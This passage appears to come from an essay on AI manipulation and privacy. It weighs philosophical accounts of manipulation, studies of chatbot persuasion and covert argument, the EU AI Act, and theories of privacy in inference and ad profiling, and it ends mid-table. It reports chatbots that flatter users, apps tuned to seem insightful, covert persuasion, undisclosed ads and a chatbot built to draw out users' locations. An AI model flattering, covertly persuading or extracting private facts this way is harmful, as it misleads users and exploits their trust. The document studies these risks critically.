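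Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as "hidden influence", the covert subversion of another person's power to decide. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* they add that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. A palm reader who senses that a client is lonely, and plays on it without her noticing, fits this definition well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), however, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans, and one of his tactics is to make her feel guilty. Tonya may see exactly what he is doing and still give in. If this guilt trip is manipulation, the influence doesn't have to be hidden.

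The philosopher Robert Noggle developed a second account, in which manipulation gives the other person a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion out of proportion to the facts. Irving's guilt trip counts as manipulation on this account if Tonya has done nothing to feel guilty about. But the account leaves open whose standard decides what is faulty. One version requires the influencer to regard the state as a mistake, while another requires only that the state be one.

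Other accounts require intent, because calling someone manipulative criticises their conduct, and a person who passes on an error in good faith has not done what a liar does. But a system that nobody designed to manipulate can have the same effect on its users as one designed to do so. A weaker requirement would be indifference, which would also cover someone who influences people by whatever works without caring whether it gives them good reasons.

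The accounts lead to different conclusions in the following four cases. In each, a recent widow hears that she has always been a good judge of people and then lends her savings to a man she has just met.

- A fraudulent medium tells her this. He knows he has no powers and presents it as a message from her husband.
- A sincere medium tells her this, believing that her husband is speaking through him.
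- A general-purpose chatbot tells her this because its training happened to reward pleasant replies.
- A companion app tells her this because the company tested several versions and kept the one whose users felt best understood.

| | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent medium | Yes; she doesn't know how he does it | Yes; she thinks her husband vouched for her judgement | Yes |
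| Sincere medium | Doubtful; he doesn't know how he does it either | Yes, if a real mistake is enough; no, if he must see it as one | No |
| Chatbot that flatters without design | Doubtful; she can't see why it said so, but nobody is targeting her | Yes, if a real mistake is enough | No |
| App tuned to seem to understand | Yes, unless the company tells her | Yes, if she credits it with insight it lacks | Depends on what the company was aiming for |

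The fraud is wrong on all three accounts. The sincere medium is harder to judge, because he leaves the widow with the same false belief and an equally empty bank account. She needs as much protection from him as from the fraud, even though his intent affects how much he is to blame.

Researchers can now measure how often a model agrees with its users' mistakes. If a company knows the figure for its own chatbot and still leaves the flattery in, it can no longer excuse that flattery as unintended.

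The app is the hardest case because there is nothing wrong with wanting users to feel understood. Decoy profiles could help. If people rate their own profiles higher after an update, but rate strangers' profiles no higher than before, the app probably describes them more accurately. If both ratings rise, the company has only made the profiles seem more accurate. If it knows this and still releases the update, it intends users to believe something false.

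None of this settles how much damage manipulation does, since the widow might have lent the money anyway. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous, so the claim that manipulative technology deprives people of their autonomy needs empirical testing.

### How a false impression could buy influence

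The main worry is that apparent insight earns trust that the system or its owner can exploit. The system describes the user in terms that would fit anyone, and she concludes that it understands her and is therefore a good judge of her situation. She then gives its later advice more weight than it deserves.

A simple model of advice-taking shows what this would mean in numbers:

new opinion = (1 − w) × own opinion + w × adviser's opinion

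Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40% chance she would be happier in a new job, and a chatbot puts it at 90%. If she gives the chatbot's estimate a weight of 0.2 and her own a weight of 0.8, she moves to 50%. If a flattering profile has raised the chatbot's weight to 0.3, she moves to 55%. The advice accounts for ten points of the change, and the false impression that the chatbot knows her accounts for another five. To measure the profile's effect, a researcher would need a second group that got the same advice without the profile.

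Forer's students took the first of these two steps when they extended their approval of a stock sketch to the questionnaire behind it. Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, come closest to testing the second. Across four online experiments, 1,339 people answered dummy personality questions and then all received the same vaguely worded report. On average, they rated its accuracy 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9, a favourable score but less enthusiastic than the ratings from Forer's class.

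Participants then looked at photographs of eight invented people and rated how willing they would be to vote for each one or, in the dating version, to message each one. Agudo and Matute tried to steer participants towards four of the people pictured. In the open condition, those four carried a badge reading "+90% compatibility". In the covert condition, the researchers had instead shown participants the four faces several times in an earlier phase, because people tend to prefer what looks familiar. The table gives the preference for those four faces in standard deviations.

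| Experiment | Open badge | Covert familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, voting | 0.56 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| 3, dating | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.24 |
| 4, voting | 0.49 | 0.26 (not significant) |
| 4, dating | 0.21 (not significant) | 0.41 |

Agudo and Matute conclude that open recommendations work for voting and covert ones for dating. The fourth experiment supports this, but the third hardly does, because its two effects were the same size and only one was statistically significant. All eight differences favoured the promoted faces.

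The experiments lack the comparison needed to test the trust argument, because everyone received the fake report, including the people in the control groups who saw no badges. The badge clearly influenced voting choices, but it might have done so just as much without the report, because participants had two seconds to judge a stranger's face and only the badge to go on besides. The covert condition is even weaker evidence about trust, because a familiar face is appealing whether or not one believes in an algorithm. Repeating the first experiment with half the participants skipping the report would be an inexpensive way to provide the missing comparison.

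Two recent experiments examine trust more directly, but neither does much to support the argument. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people a decision about flood defences in the fictional city of Harborview. Participants read a recommendation from experts and then talked to an assistant, based on GPT-5.4, that argued against it. Depending on the group, the assistant said it would explain things in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies, used a warm tone with praise and emojis, did both, or did neither. The plain, neutral assistant persuaded people most. Tailoring and warmth each made the assistant less persuasive, and combining them only brought it back to about the neutral assistant's level. People who trusted the assistant more were more easily persuaded, but trust did not explain the effects of tailoring or warmth.

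In a five-day Google DeepMind trial, personalised models made people feel that the models knew them. This makes it a better test than one in which an assistant repeats a hobby the user typed in five minutes earlier, which isn't likely to seem insightful. At the end of the trial, Akbulut and colleagues had participants choose among a model's suggestions for unusual uses of a household item, some of them impossible. People who had used a personalised model accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. Those whose model had remembered earlier sessions accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, by 0.17 standard deviations, though this result was exploratory. Feeling known may therefore make people a little more receptive to reasonable ideas, but there was no sign that it made them gullible.

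### Does knowing the person help to persuade her?

A system that knows its user might be more dangerous than one that only seems to, because it could choose the argument most likely to persuade her.

Early evidence suggested that knowing someone's personality makes them easier to persuade. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write iPhone advertisements for different personalities, using prompts as short as a request for an ad for "someone who is reserved and quiet". They asked 120 people which of two ads, written for opposite personalities, they found more effective. More extraverted people preferred the ad for extraverts, and the same pattern held for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. A repeat with 471 people found the same three effects at roughly half to three-quarters of the size.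 Telling participants that an AI had written the ads to suit particular personalities made no significant difference.

In those two studies, however, each ad for one personality competed with an ad for the opposite one. A shy person may prefer the quiet ad because it suits him or because the loud one puts him off, and an ordinary ad might have done as well as the quiet one. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, separated these possibilities by showing people appeals for cancer charities that were generic, tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion, or tailored to somebody else's. Readers could donate part of a ten-cent bonus. In the first experiment, with 658 people, the mistargeted appeals did worse. Correct tailoring brought a gain only in the second, with 642. A system's wrong guess about its reader can therefore reduce persuasion more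 than a correct guess would have increased it.

Larger studies of political conversation have found little benefit from tailoring. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which models argued for positions on British politics with about 77,000 people, reports that personalising the arguments, whether through instructions or training, had a small effect compared with the choice of model, its later training and the rhetorical strategy. Holding a conversation helped much more than personalising did, and GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a single written message.

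The best models seem to be persuasive because of how much they say. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with laypeople, champion debaters and professional canvassers. The models changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters and 5.9 more than the canvassers. They also raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as canvassers who specialised in the charity's cause.

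Hackenburg and colleagues found that models could persuade people more effectively than coached debaters without having a profile of them. The study did not vary how much the models knew about people, so it can't show that personal knowledge is useless. The models averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the claims fell to about 12 and the advantage over coached debaters vanished. Across all conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

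The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, on the other person's values, or on open questions and reflective listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the factual ones. Drawing people out and reflecting their concerns back to them, as a cold reader does, gave the persuaders no measurable advantage on questions of policy. It might still help with a personal decision, such as whether to leave a husband, where the relevant facts are mostly about the person herself.

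Bodily cues may be an exception. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against opinions they held. In some conversations, the researchers secretly gave the model the person's heart rate and pupil size, which a palmist might try to judge by eye. People rated the model 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness with these signals and 2.33 without. Across all conversations, including those after the researchers had revealed the sensing, people moved towards the model's position in 25 of 47 with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

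These effects are large, but the study was very small, and the signals may not have caused them. When Wei and colleagues switched the sensing on, they also told the model to work out the person's state and choose a tone to suit it. They removed that instruction when they switched the sensing off, so the model may simply have argued better because it was told to adapt. It also asked fewer questions with the sensing on, which would make it sound more confident. Giving the model another participant's heart rate would show whether it was responding to the person's own signals.

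### Covert argument over eight weeks

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot is especially persuasive over time when it hides its intent. They assigned some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and a third group had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

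| | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the eight weeks. This comparison measures what covert persuasion achieves in ordinary use, which is more useful for judging the political risk. It doesn't show that a covert argument is a tenth as persuasive as an open one, since people may seldom have raised the subject. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that the persuasive power models show in studies has not appeared in the real world.

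This limit may not apply to apparent insight. Few people ask a chatbot to change their mind about tax, but many ask one what they should do, as clients ask mediums. They bring up the subject themselves and listen to the answer, so they resemble the people in the open conversation more than those in the covert group. However, nobody has shown that an effect on views about economic policy carries over to a decision about a marriage.

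Covert influence may also work better on choices people care less about, since it is easier to steer someone towards one brand of headphones than to reverse their view on an economic policy. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its answers* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes research on personalised advertising that a chatbot does not disclose. Many participants said that the AI had influenced their decisions. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, so this is weaker evidence than a measured change in their decisions.

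These results don't fit well with the account of manipulation as hidden influence. The persuaders' power did not come from secrecy, and disclosure doesn't necessarily weaken it. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, told some participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief still fell by 9 points. This was not detectably less than with the standard version, though the margin of error allows for an effect up to 6 points smaller. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that some preparation does help. The results may differ partly because people have less reason to resist arguments that are true. Hiding an influence could still make it wrong, even where it doesn't make it stronger.

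### Generic advice that the user knows is generic

A stock statement can do someone good, as Willison conceded about horoscopes. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that he tends to put off difficult conversations. If he knows that most people do, and the statement still makes him think of a call he owes his father, it has been useful without being specific to him.

This isn't manipulation under any of the three accounts. He knows how the sentence came about, has no false belief about its source, and chose the exercise himself. A fair test of such a product is whether users would still value the answer after learning that everyone gets the same one, and someone who paid for a personal analysis would probably want a refund.

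The defence depends on the user knowing what she is dealing with, and people's confidence that they know is a poor guide to whether they do. In the Harborview experiment, participants who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted the assistant's competence less, yet followed its advice more. This knowledge also fades as people use a chatbot. A woman may begin by treating its remarks as prompts for thought, then start to treat them as findings after several happen to fit. The man with the overdue phone call loses little if that happens to him, but the risk is greater if the next remark is about whether he should stop taking his tablets.

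### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It covers systems that use subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must also be intended to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

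The Act does not cover the two mediums unless they use an AI system, though they may be breaking other laws. The outcome in the other two cases depends on the details.

| Condition | Chatbot that flatters without design | App tuned to seem to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Doubtful, as nobody chose it for that purpose | Likely, if the company knew the impression was false |
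| Impairs an informed decision | Possible; the effect is enough | Possible; the aim or the effect is enough |
| Changes the decision | Doubtful, if she had already made up her mind | Doubtful, without a comparison group |
| Significant harm | Yes, if she loses her savings | Yes, if she loses her savings; probably not, if she only pays for another month |

The Act contains elements of each of the philosophical accounts. The subliminal techniques it covers are hidden influence, the impaired decisions resemble Noggle's faulty mental states, and the word "purposefully" introduces intent. But according to a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, a company need not intend the harm, as long as the harm results from the manipulative practice. The unintentionally flattering chatbot is therefore not automatically exempt, though a regulator would have to explain how a technique nobody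 chose can be purposeful.

The requirement of significant harm would exclude most apparent insight. If a dating site copied Agudo and Matute's experiment, giving users a fake personality report and then showing them made-up compatibility badges, the technique would be deceptive and might well change whom people wrote to. But writing to an unsuitable stranger is hardly a significant harm. A false profile that persuaded people to give up medical treatment could cause significant harm.

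Proving that a user would have decided differently is also hard, because a regulator who examines one widow's loan can't see what she would have done without the flattery. But the company that tuned the app compared versions on thousands of users before choosing one, and its test results could show both that the chosen version changed people's decisions and that the company knew it.

Article 5 also bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where this distorts behaviour and causes significant harm. The list does not include grief, so the ban might protect a widow who is old or in serious financial difficulty, but probably not one who is only bereaved, like the woman in Mulholland's story when she first sat down with the character reader.

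## Whether an inference can violate privacy

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a wedding menu with no alcohol, even in the sauces, and for a polite way to refuse a toast. The chatbot correctly infers that he is a recovering alcoholic, something he has told almost nobody. It doesn't try to influence him, so it hasn't manipulated him, and he typed the requests himself. Philosophers disagree about whether inferring his alcoholism from them could violate his privacy.

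### Inference as ordinary thinking

People often draw conclusions from what others tell them. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) turns this into a rule he calls the Inference Principle: someone who has obtained information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

In one of Mainz's examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis at home. Tom knows that people on dialysis have kidneys that don't work properly. Smith doesn't, and he wouldn't want Tom to know about his kidneys. But Smith mentioned the dialysis voluntarily, Tom learned the medical fact from a textbook, and combining the two is simple logic. Mainz argues that if none of these steps was wrong, it is hard to see how drawing the conclusion could be wrong.

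Mainz also sees no privacy violation when a computer draws the conclusion. In his example, Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and discovers that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican. His neighbour Jones has told him about owning one for months, so Tim can use the model to predict Jones's vote, which Jones wanted to keep to himself. Mainz adds that a person who gives up privacy over a piece of information also gives it up over everything that follows from it. This argument is more convincing for Smith than for Jones, because owning the truck doesn't entail voting Republican, and the prediction needs facts about thousands of other owners, which Jones neither supplied nor knew.

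Mainz also appeals to the common view that thoughts alone can't violate anyone's rights. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held in an influential 1975 essay that one can violate a man's privacy by looking at or listening to him, but not by "simply knowing something about him". *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy* goes further, arguing that acquiring information is something that happens to a person, not an action, so we can have rights only against the means others use to get information and the uses they make of it.

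These points about thinking are a better defense of Tom than of a chat company. Tom can't help knowing what dialysis is for, but a company decides whether to run a program over a user's old conversations and whether to save the results, and those decisions are actions.

The principle also permits less than it seems to. Mainz accepts that Tom might have obtained the information by deception if he had asked about the dialysis because he knew what the answer would reveal and knew that Smith didn't. The same objection would apply to a chatbot like the one Staab and colleagues simulated, which made friendly conversation to learn where its users lived. Mainz also accepts that people can use a legitimate inference wrongly. His defense covers a system that answers questions in good faith and draws conclusions along the way.

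### Rights over what others can work out

In *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2018), Rumbold and Wilson argue that nobody can waive a right by accident. Thomson thought that a woman who absent-mindedly leaves a private picture where visitors can hardly avoid seeing it has waived her right to keep it private. Rumbold and Wilson reply that a driver who leaves his keys in the car hasn't given the car away. If your neighbours quarrel so loudly that you can't help hearing them, you can still avoid listening closely, and you shouldn't repeat what they said.

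Rumbold and Wilson extend this to inferences with the example of Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA online to promote medical research. She doesn't realise that a specialist can tell from it that she has a rare genetic disorder. Brian, a researcher, works this out and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish her DNA but not her diagnosis, so they conclude that Brian violates her right to privacy.

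Brian's case is easy because he goes to the newspapers. In a harder case, Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party, and he deduces her condition from the stories she tells. Rumbold and Wilson accept that Holmes infringes her right to privacy just by making the effort to work it out, even if he never tells anyone. They then limit the duty not to make such inferences in several ways.

- Nobody has a duty to avoid a conclusion he can't help drawing. One mouthful of a friend's coq au vin may show that she didn't spend the summer training as a chef.
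- The duty applies only if he has reason to think that the information was private and that she would want to keep it so.
- A good enough reason, such as a criminal investigation, can justify the infringement.
- Judgements of character are exempt, because whether someone is wise or modest is for other people to decide.

Mainz replies that a person can waive a right without meaning to if consent depends on what she communicates. He also thinks the duty would require absurd precautions. Tim would have to put his fingers in his ears if he knew that hearing about the truck would make him guess Jones's politics. This is a good objection to imposing the duty on neighbours, but a chat company can comply more easily, by planning the wedding menu without adding a note about the man's drinking.

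Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, asks whether statistical inference can violate privacy the way looking inside someone's safe with an X-ray device does. One difference is that statistics usually justify only a degree of confidence. If most pit bulls are dangerous, a particular one probably is, but it may be gentle. Munch argues that the two methods need not differ morally when they are about equally reliable. Mainz replies that the X-ray user obtained his evidence illegitimately and the statistician may not have. So they disagree about whether the owner's complaint is that someone used a forbidden method or that someone now knows what is in the safe.

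Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity avoids choosing between these. It holds that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. As Rumbold and Wilson summarise it, those norms depend on the type of information, the terms on which it is shared, and the roles of its subject, sender and recipient. The man with the wedding menu gave a chatbot some facts so that it could plan a meal. Inferring that he avoids alcohol and leaving the rum out of the dessert serves that purpose, but recording that he has a drinking problem and bringing this up when he asks about life insurance probably doesn't.

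The theory therefore neither permits nor forbids inference in general. It is weak here because chat systems are too new to have settled norms. A user may treat the same chatbot as a search engine one day and as a confidant another, and different norms would apply.

### A lucky guess, a sound inference and a mistake

Three versions of the man's story show where these views differ. In the first, he has asked only about a spreadsheet, and the chatbot guesses without evidence that he is in recovery. In the second, it infers this from the menu, the toast and a question about marking a year of meetings. In the third, it infers the same thing from the menu and the toast, but he is avoiding alcohol because of a medicine.

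| | Lucky guess | Sound inference | False inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference Principle | No violation | No violation, if the company obtained his messages legitimately | No violation |
| Rumbold and Wilson | No private fact obtained until he confirms it | Infringes his right, if the company has reason to think he would keep this private and could have avoided it | Unclear, because the conclusion contains no private fact |
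| Contextual integrity | Depends on who hears it | Depends on who receives it and why | Depends on who receives it and why |

A lucky guess gives the chatbot no new information. If one user in 50 is in recovery, the guess has a 2% chance of being right, and making it doesn't raise that chance. The chatbot gains information only when the man types "How did you know?" He confirms the guess in the false belief that the chatbot already knew, as a client does when a psychic fishes for details. If somebody designed the chatbot to draw out such confirmations, even Mainz could object that it obtained the information by deception.

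Mainz's real disagreement with Rumbold and Wilson is over the sound inference. Rumbold and Wilson have the better argument if the company stores the conclusion, since storing it is optional and most people would want to keep such information private. If the chatbot only adjusts the menu and keeps no record, Mainz's comparison with ordinary thinking fits much better.

On one common account, which Munch discusses in *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, a person has privacy when others lack access to facts about him. A false inference gives them no such access, so his privacy is intact. Mainz finds it strange to suppose that a false belief about someone could violate his right to privacy. But Hernández (2025), in *The Epistemology of Privacy*, distinguishes having privacy from having a right to it, and someone could violate the right without reducing the privacy. Munch suggests that trying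 to get private information can be wrong because of what the attempt might have uncovered. A company that searches a man's messages for signs of alcoholism may therefore wrong him even if its conclusion is false.

*Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods* (2025) describes a case in which someone reads John's private letter and talks about it. The letter says something terrible about his father that turns out to be untrue. John might feel relieved that no real secret came out, or he might say he was harmed anyway because the embarrassment is much the same. His complaint is stronger than the wedding guest's because someone also read his letter without permission.

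*Analogous Wrongs* (Schneider, 2024) gives another explanation of how a belief can violate privacy. Schneider argues, by analogy with discrimination, that such a belief is wrong because it relies on illicit reasons. On this view, if a system inferred from the man's nationality that he had a drinking problem, he could complain whether or not the inference was correct.

### How well people predict what their words reveal

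If people knew what their messages gave away, one could argue that they accept the inferences by typing. Mainz comes close to this when he remarks that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online, and that they should sometimes have been more careful. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how well people can predict such inferences. (PII is personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers.)

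In one study, 240 American adults each saw four short texts from a set of 32. Each text was a synthetic online comment from which a language model could infer one of eight facts about the fictional writer, such as age, income or occupation. Participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of the eight facts.

On average, participants recognised the inferable fact 48% of the time. Choosing at random among the five possible answers would give 40%, because two of the five counted as a yes. Participants did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% recognised all four inferable facts, and 14% recognised none. Frequent chatbot users did no better than occasional ones.

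People were somewhat better at identifying inferable facts than the comparison with 40% suggests, because someone who said yes to everything would score 100%. A second score, which also counts correct rejections of the other seven facts, implies that participants ruled out about 68% of those seven. They therefore said yes to at most 32% of them, compared with 48% of the inferable facts.

The scoring was also harsh in places. One text begins "Turning 30 was chill for me", but participants lost credit for saying that it revealed the writer's age, because the fact they were supposed to find was that the writer drives a taxi. Another writer has finally learned to sort laundry, and the model inferred from this that the writer was single. A participant who saw no evidence of that arguably reasoned better than the model.

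Wang and colleagues then told participants which fact a model could infer and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it without changing the meaning. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Rescriber is a tool designed to remove explicit personal details. In texts where it found something to remove, it succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer words.

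People often changed the wording but left the cue in place. One text described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace", but the model could still infer Munich. A participant succeeded by changing the monarch to a man and the palace to a "local ghost story spot". In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time and generalising 67%. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of successes and failures in this sample, so the percentages show which strategy works better but exaggerate how often either works.

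In ordinary use, nobody tells the user which fact to hide. If she notices 48% of the inferable facts and successfully hides 28% of those, she will hide about 13% of the inferable facts. She may do worse, since the participants knew the study was about privacy. But she may try harder to hide her own secrets than they did to hide a fictional stranger's. Among the participants, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four inferences, and 28% were not concerned about any.

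These results make it hard to claim that users consented to each inference, or that they were careless not to prevent it. A user could still consent to inference in general, as a patient agrees to a scan without knowing what it will find. But the patient knows that the doctor is looking for illness, while someone who asks a chat system for a menu may not know that it is inferring anything about them.

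The results are consistent with Mainz's principle, which requires only that the company obtained the user's words legitimately, not that she agreed to the conclusions. They give more support to Rumbold and Wilson's view that people keep their right over anything they didn't realise they were revealing, because people turn out to reveal a lot without realising it.

### What 18 people thought of their own inferences

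Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a model could infer from their own conversations. Their tool used excerpts from up to 100 recent conversations per person to infer details about identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. After browsing the results for about 15 minutes, participants picked one inference of each kind that stood out to them. For each kind, the tool then added the remaining inference it rated most sensitive. This gave 215 inferences in total, as one person had one too few.

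The 18 participants were mostly curious. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average ratings were 4.33 for interested, 1.67 for upset and 1.72 for afraid. One compared the experience to reading a journal. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort rating was 3.97. Still, 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising.

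| Participants' rating of the inference | Number | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Neither | 82 | 4.82 |

People are predictably uncomfortable with inferences they find intrusive, since the two ratings measure nearly the same thing. The effect of surprise is more informative, although it relies partly on a group of just 12 inferences. An inference surprises people when they hadn't realised what they were revealing, and Rumbold and Wilson say that people in that position haven't waived their right to privacy. When the tool suggested that one woman might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected the system to reach it from her conversations. Discomfort doesn't prove that anyone violated a right, but here it was greater in the kind of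 case where Rumbold and Wilson say people keep that right.

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be if different recipients used each inference.

| Recipient and use | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

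Contextual integrity would predict the gap between the platform and the outsiders. Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy gave the platform an average rating of 3.56. One said that help with emails was worth the loss of privacy, and that they had chosen to make that trade. But the study paired each recipient with a different use, so the ratings can't show whether the recipient or the use mattered more. People might object just as much if the platform itself used the inferences to target ads.

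Participants also cared about why they had typed something. One had brainstormed ideas for a course on acting for business, and the tool inferred a personal interest in acting. Others objected when it treated the contents of pasted documents as facts about them. Twelve of the 18 complained about inferences outside their main use of ChatGPT, such as inferences about family matters from an account used for work.

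This is a small study of people who knew a lot about AI and were willing to let researchers process their chats. People who would hate the idea probably didn't volunteer. The inferences came from the researchers' own tool, so they don't show what OpenAI's systems infer or keep. Participants and the tool selected these inferences for being striking or sensitive, so they weren't a random sample of the tool's output.

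The 77% accuracy figure needs the most caution, because the study had no decoy profiles and people may have accepted statements that would fit anyone. Forer's students accepted about ten of his thirteen stock sentences, which is also 77%. The tool showed participants the messages behind each inference, which helps them check facts such as a job or a hobby, but is less help with a trait such as perseverance under strain, which most people could find in their own messages. The comfort ratings are less open to this objection, because even a generic statement can cause real discomfort.

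### Exposure and misdescription

An inference can harm someone by revealing something true that she wanted to keep to herself, or by describing her wrongly. Monteiro and colleagues found both. In 15 cases, participants were uncomfortable with an inference they rated as accurate, including one about legal records related to gender identity and another that revealed unpublished research. In 22 cases, they were uncomfortable with an inference they considered inaccurate. The tool had given one person somebody else's name and described a single request by another as a habit.

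Inaccurate inferences also caused discomfort more reliably than accurate ones. People were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 inferences they rated accurate, or 9%. They rated about 34 as inaccurate, and if the study used the same cut-offs at both ends of the scale, they were uncomfortable with roughly two-thirds of those. Considering only the exposure of secrets therefore misses much of what users dislike about inference. This matters most for the people models misdescribe most often, such as the women Llama misclassified as men.

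The two harms need different remedies. An exposed user wants the system to forget the fact or keep it from others, and correcting the record would make things worse. A misdescribed user wants a correction, but making it can reveal private facts about her. If the chatbot tells the wedding guest's family that he is an alcoholic, he can correct them only by telling them about his medicine and perhaps the illness it treats.

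A Barnum statement reveals hardly anything about a user, because it is true of nearly everyone. It can still make her feel exposed if she thinks the system worked it out from her messages. The remark about social isolation might have had this effect on many people. A user who believes the system already knows about her may then start to confide in it and reveal private information.

Stock statements are also true of nearly everyone, though each is false of somebody. Forer's sentence about self-criticism apparently misdescribed one of his students. A more serious problem arises when someone else reads a true statement without knowing that it is generic. Suppose a head teacher asks a chatbot to summarise one applicant's letter, and the summary mentions that she sometimes doubts her own decisions. The other applicants doubt theirs too, but he has read this only about her and may give the job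 to somebody else because of it.

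## Profiling by companies and other recipients

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to fill nail holes in a wall, and it guesses that she is about to leave a rented flat. If it uses the guess only to recommend a filler that landlords accept, the guess has few consequences. It becomes part of a profile when the company records "moving house soon" against her account, combines it with her later questions about van hire and schools in Leeds, keeps the result for a year and passes it on. By then she may be listed as "family moving to Leeds", although she was only helping her son move.

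Each step makes the mistake harder to catch. In the chat, she could have noticed the odd advice and mentioned her son. She is much less likely to see an entry in an advertising system, and whoever receives it may not know which messages it came from or how uncertain it was. Monteiro and colleagues' research tool attached a confidence score and the source messages to every inference, but a label such as "moving house soon" can be passed on without either.

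Mistakes also accumulate as a profile grows. If a profile has 20 independent entries, each with a 90% chance of being right, all 20 will be right for only about 12% of people.

Some recipients of chat logs can infer things about users that the chat company never did. Zaman and Garimella point out that companies share logs with researchers, release them as public datasets, retain them under court orders and prepare them for advertising, usually after removing names and other identifiers. Their model could still infer most users' countries after they removed explicit self-descriptions, so anyone who holds such logs can start a new profile from them.

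### Why a wrong guess can still pay

In a hypothetical example, a removals firm wants to advertise to a million chatbot users, of whom 20,000 are about to move. The chat company's system labels 40,000 users as movers, but only 10,000 of them are, so three in four of those labels are wrong. Showing the ad to one user costs the firm 3 cents. One in 100 movers who see the ad books, which earns the firm $40, and nobody else does.

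| | Ads to everyone | Ads to labelled users |
|---|---|---|
| People who see the ad | 1,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Movers among them | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of the ads | $30,000 | $1,200 |
| Earnings from bookings | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Result | $22,000 loss | $2,800 profit |

Showing the ad costs 3 cents per person and earns 40 cents on average when that person is a mover, so the campaign makes money as long as more than 7.5% of labelled people are movers. The firm has no reason to check whether the label fits the woman with the nail holes, because being wrong about her costs it 3 cents.

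The mistake also does her almost no harm if all she sees is an irrelevant ad. But her employer might obtain the same label and pass her over for promotion because she seems about to leave. An employer who relied on the label would be wrong about three people in four, and each of them would suffer the full consequences. The errors may also repeatedly affect the same groups, as they did the women whom Zaman and Garimella's model misclassified as men.

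### What OpenAI, Meta and Google use for advertising

The three companies give different answers on whether they use conversations to choose ads, and one company's answer can vary by product.

| Product | What the company uses for ads | What the user can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Free and Go plans | The current chat; with personalisation on, also past chats, memories and reactions to ads | Personalisation, or all ads by paying more or accepting lower limits |
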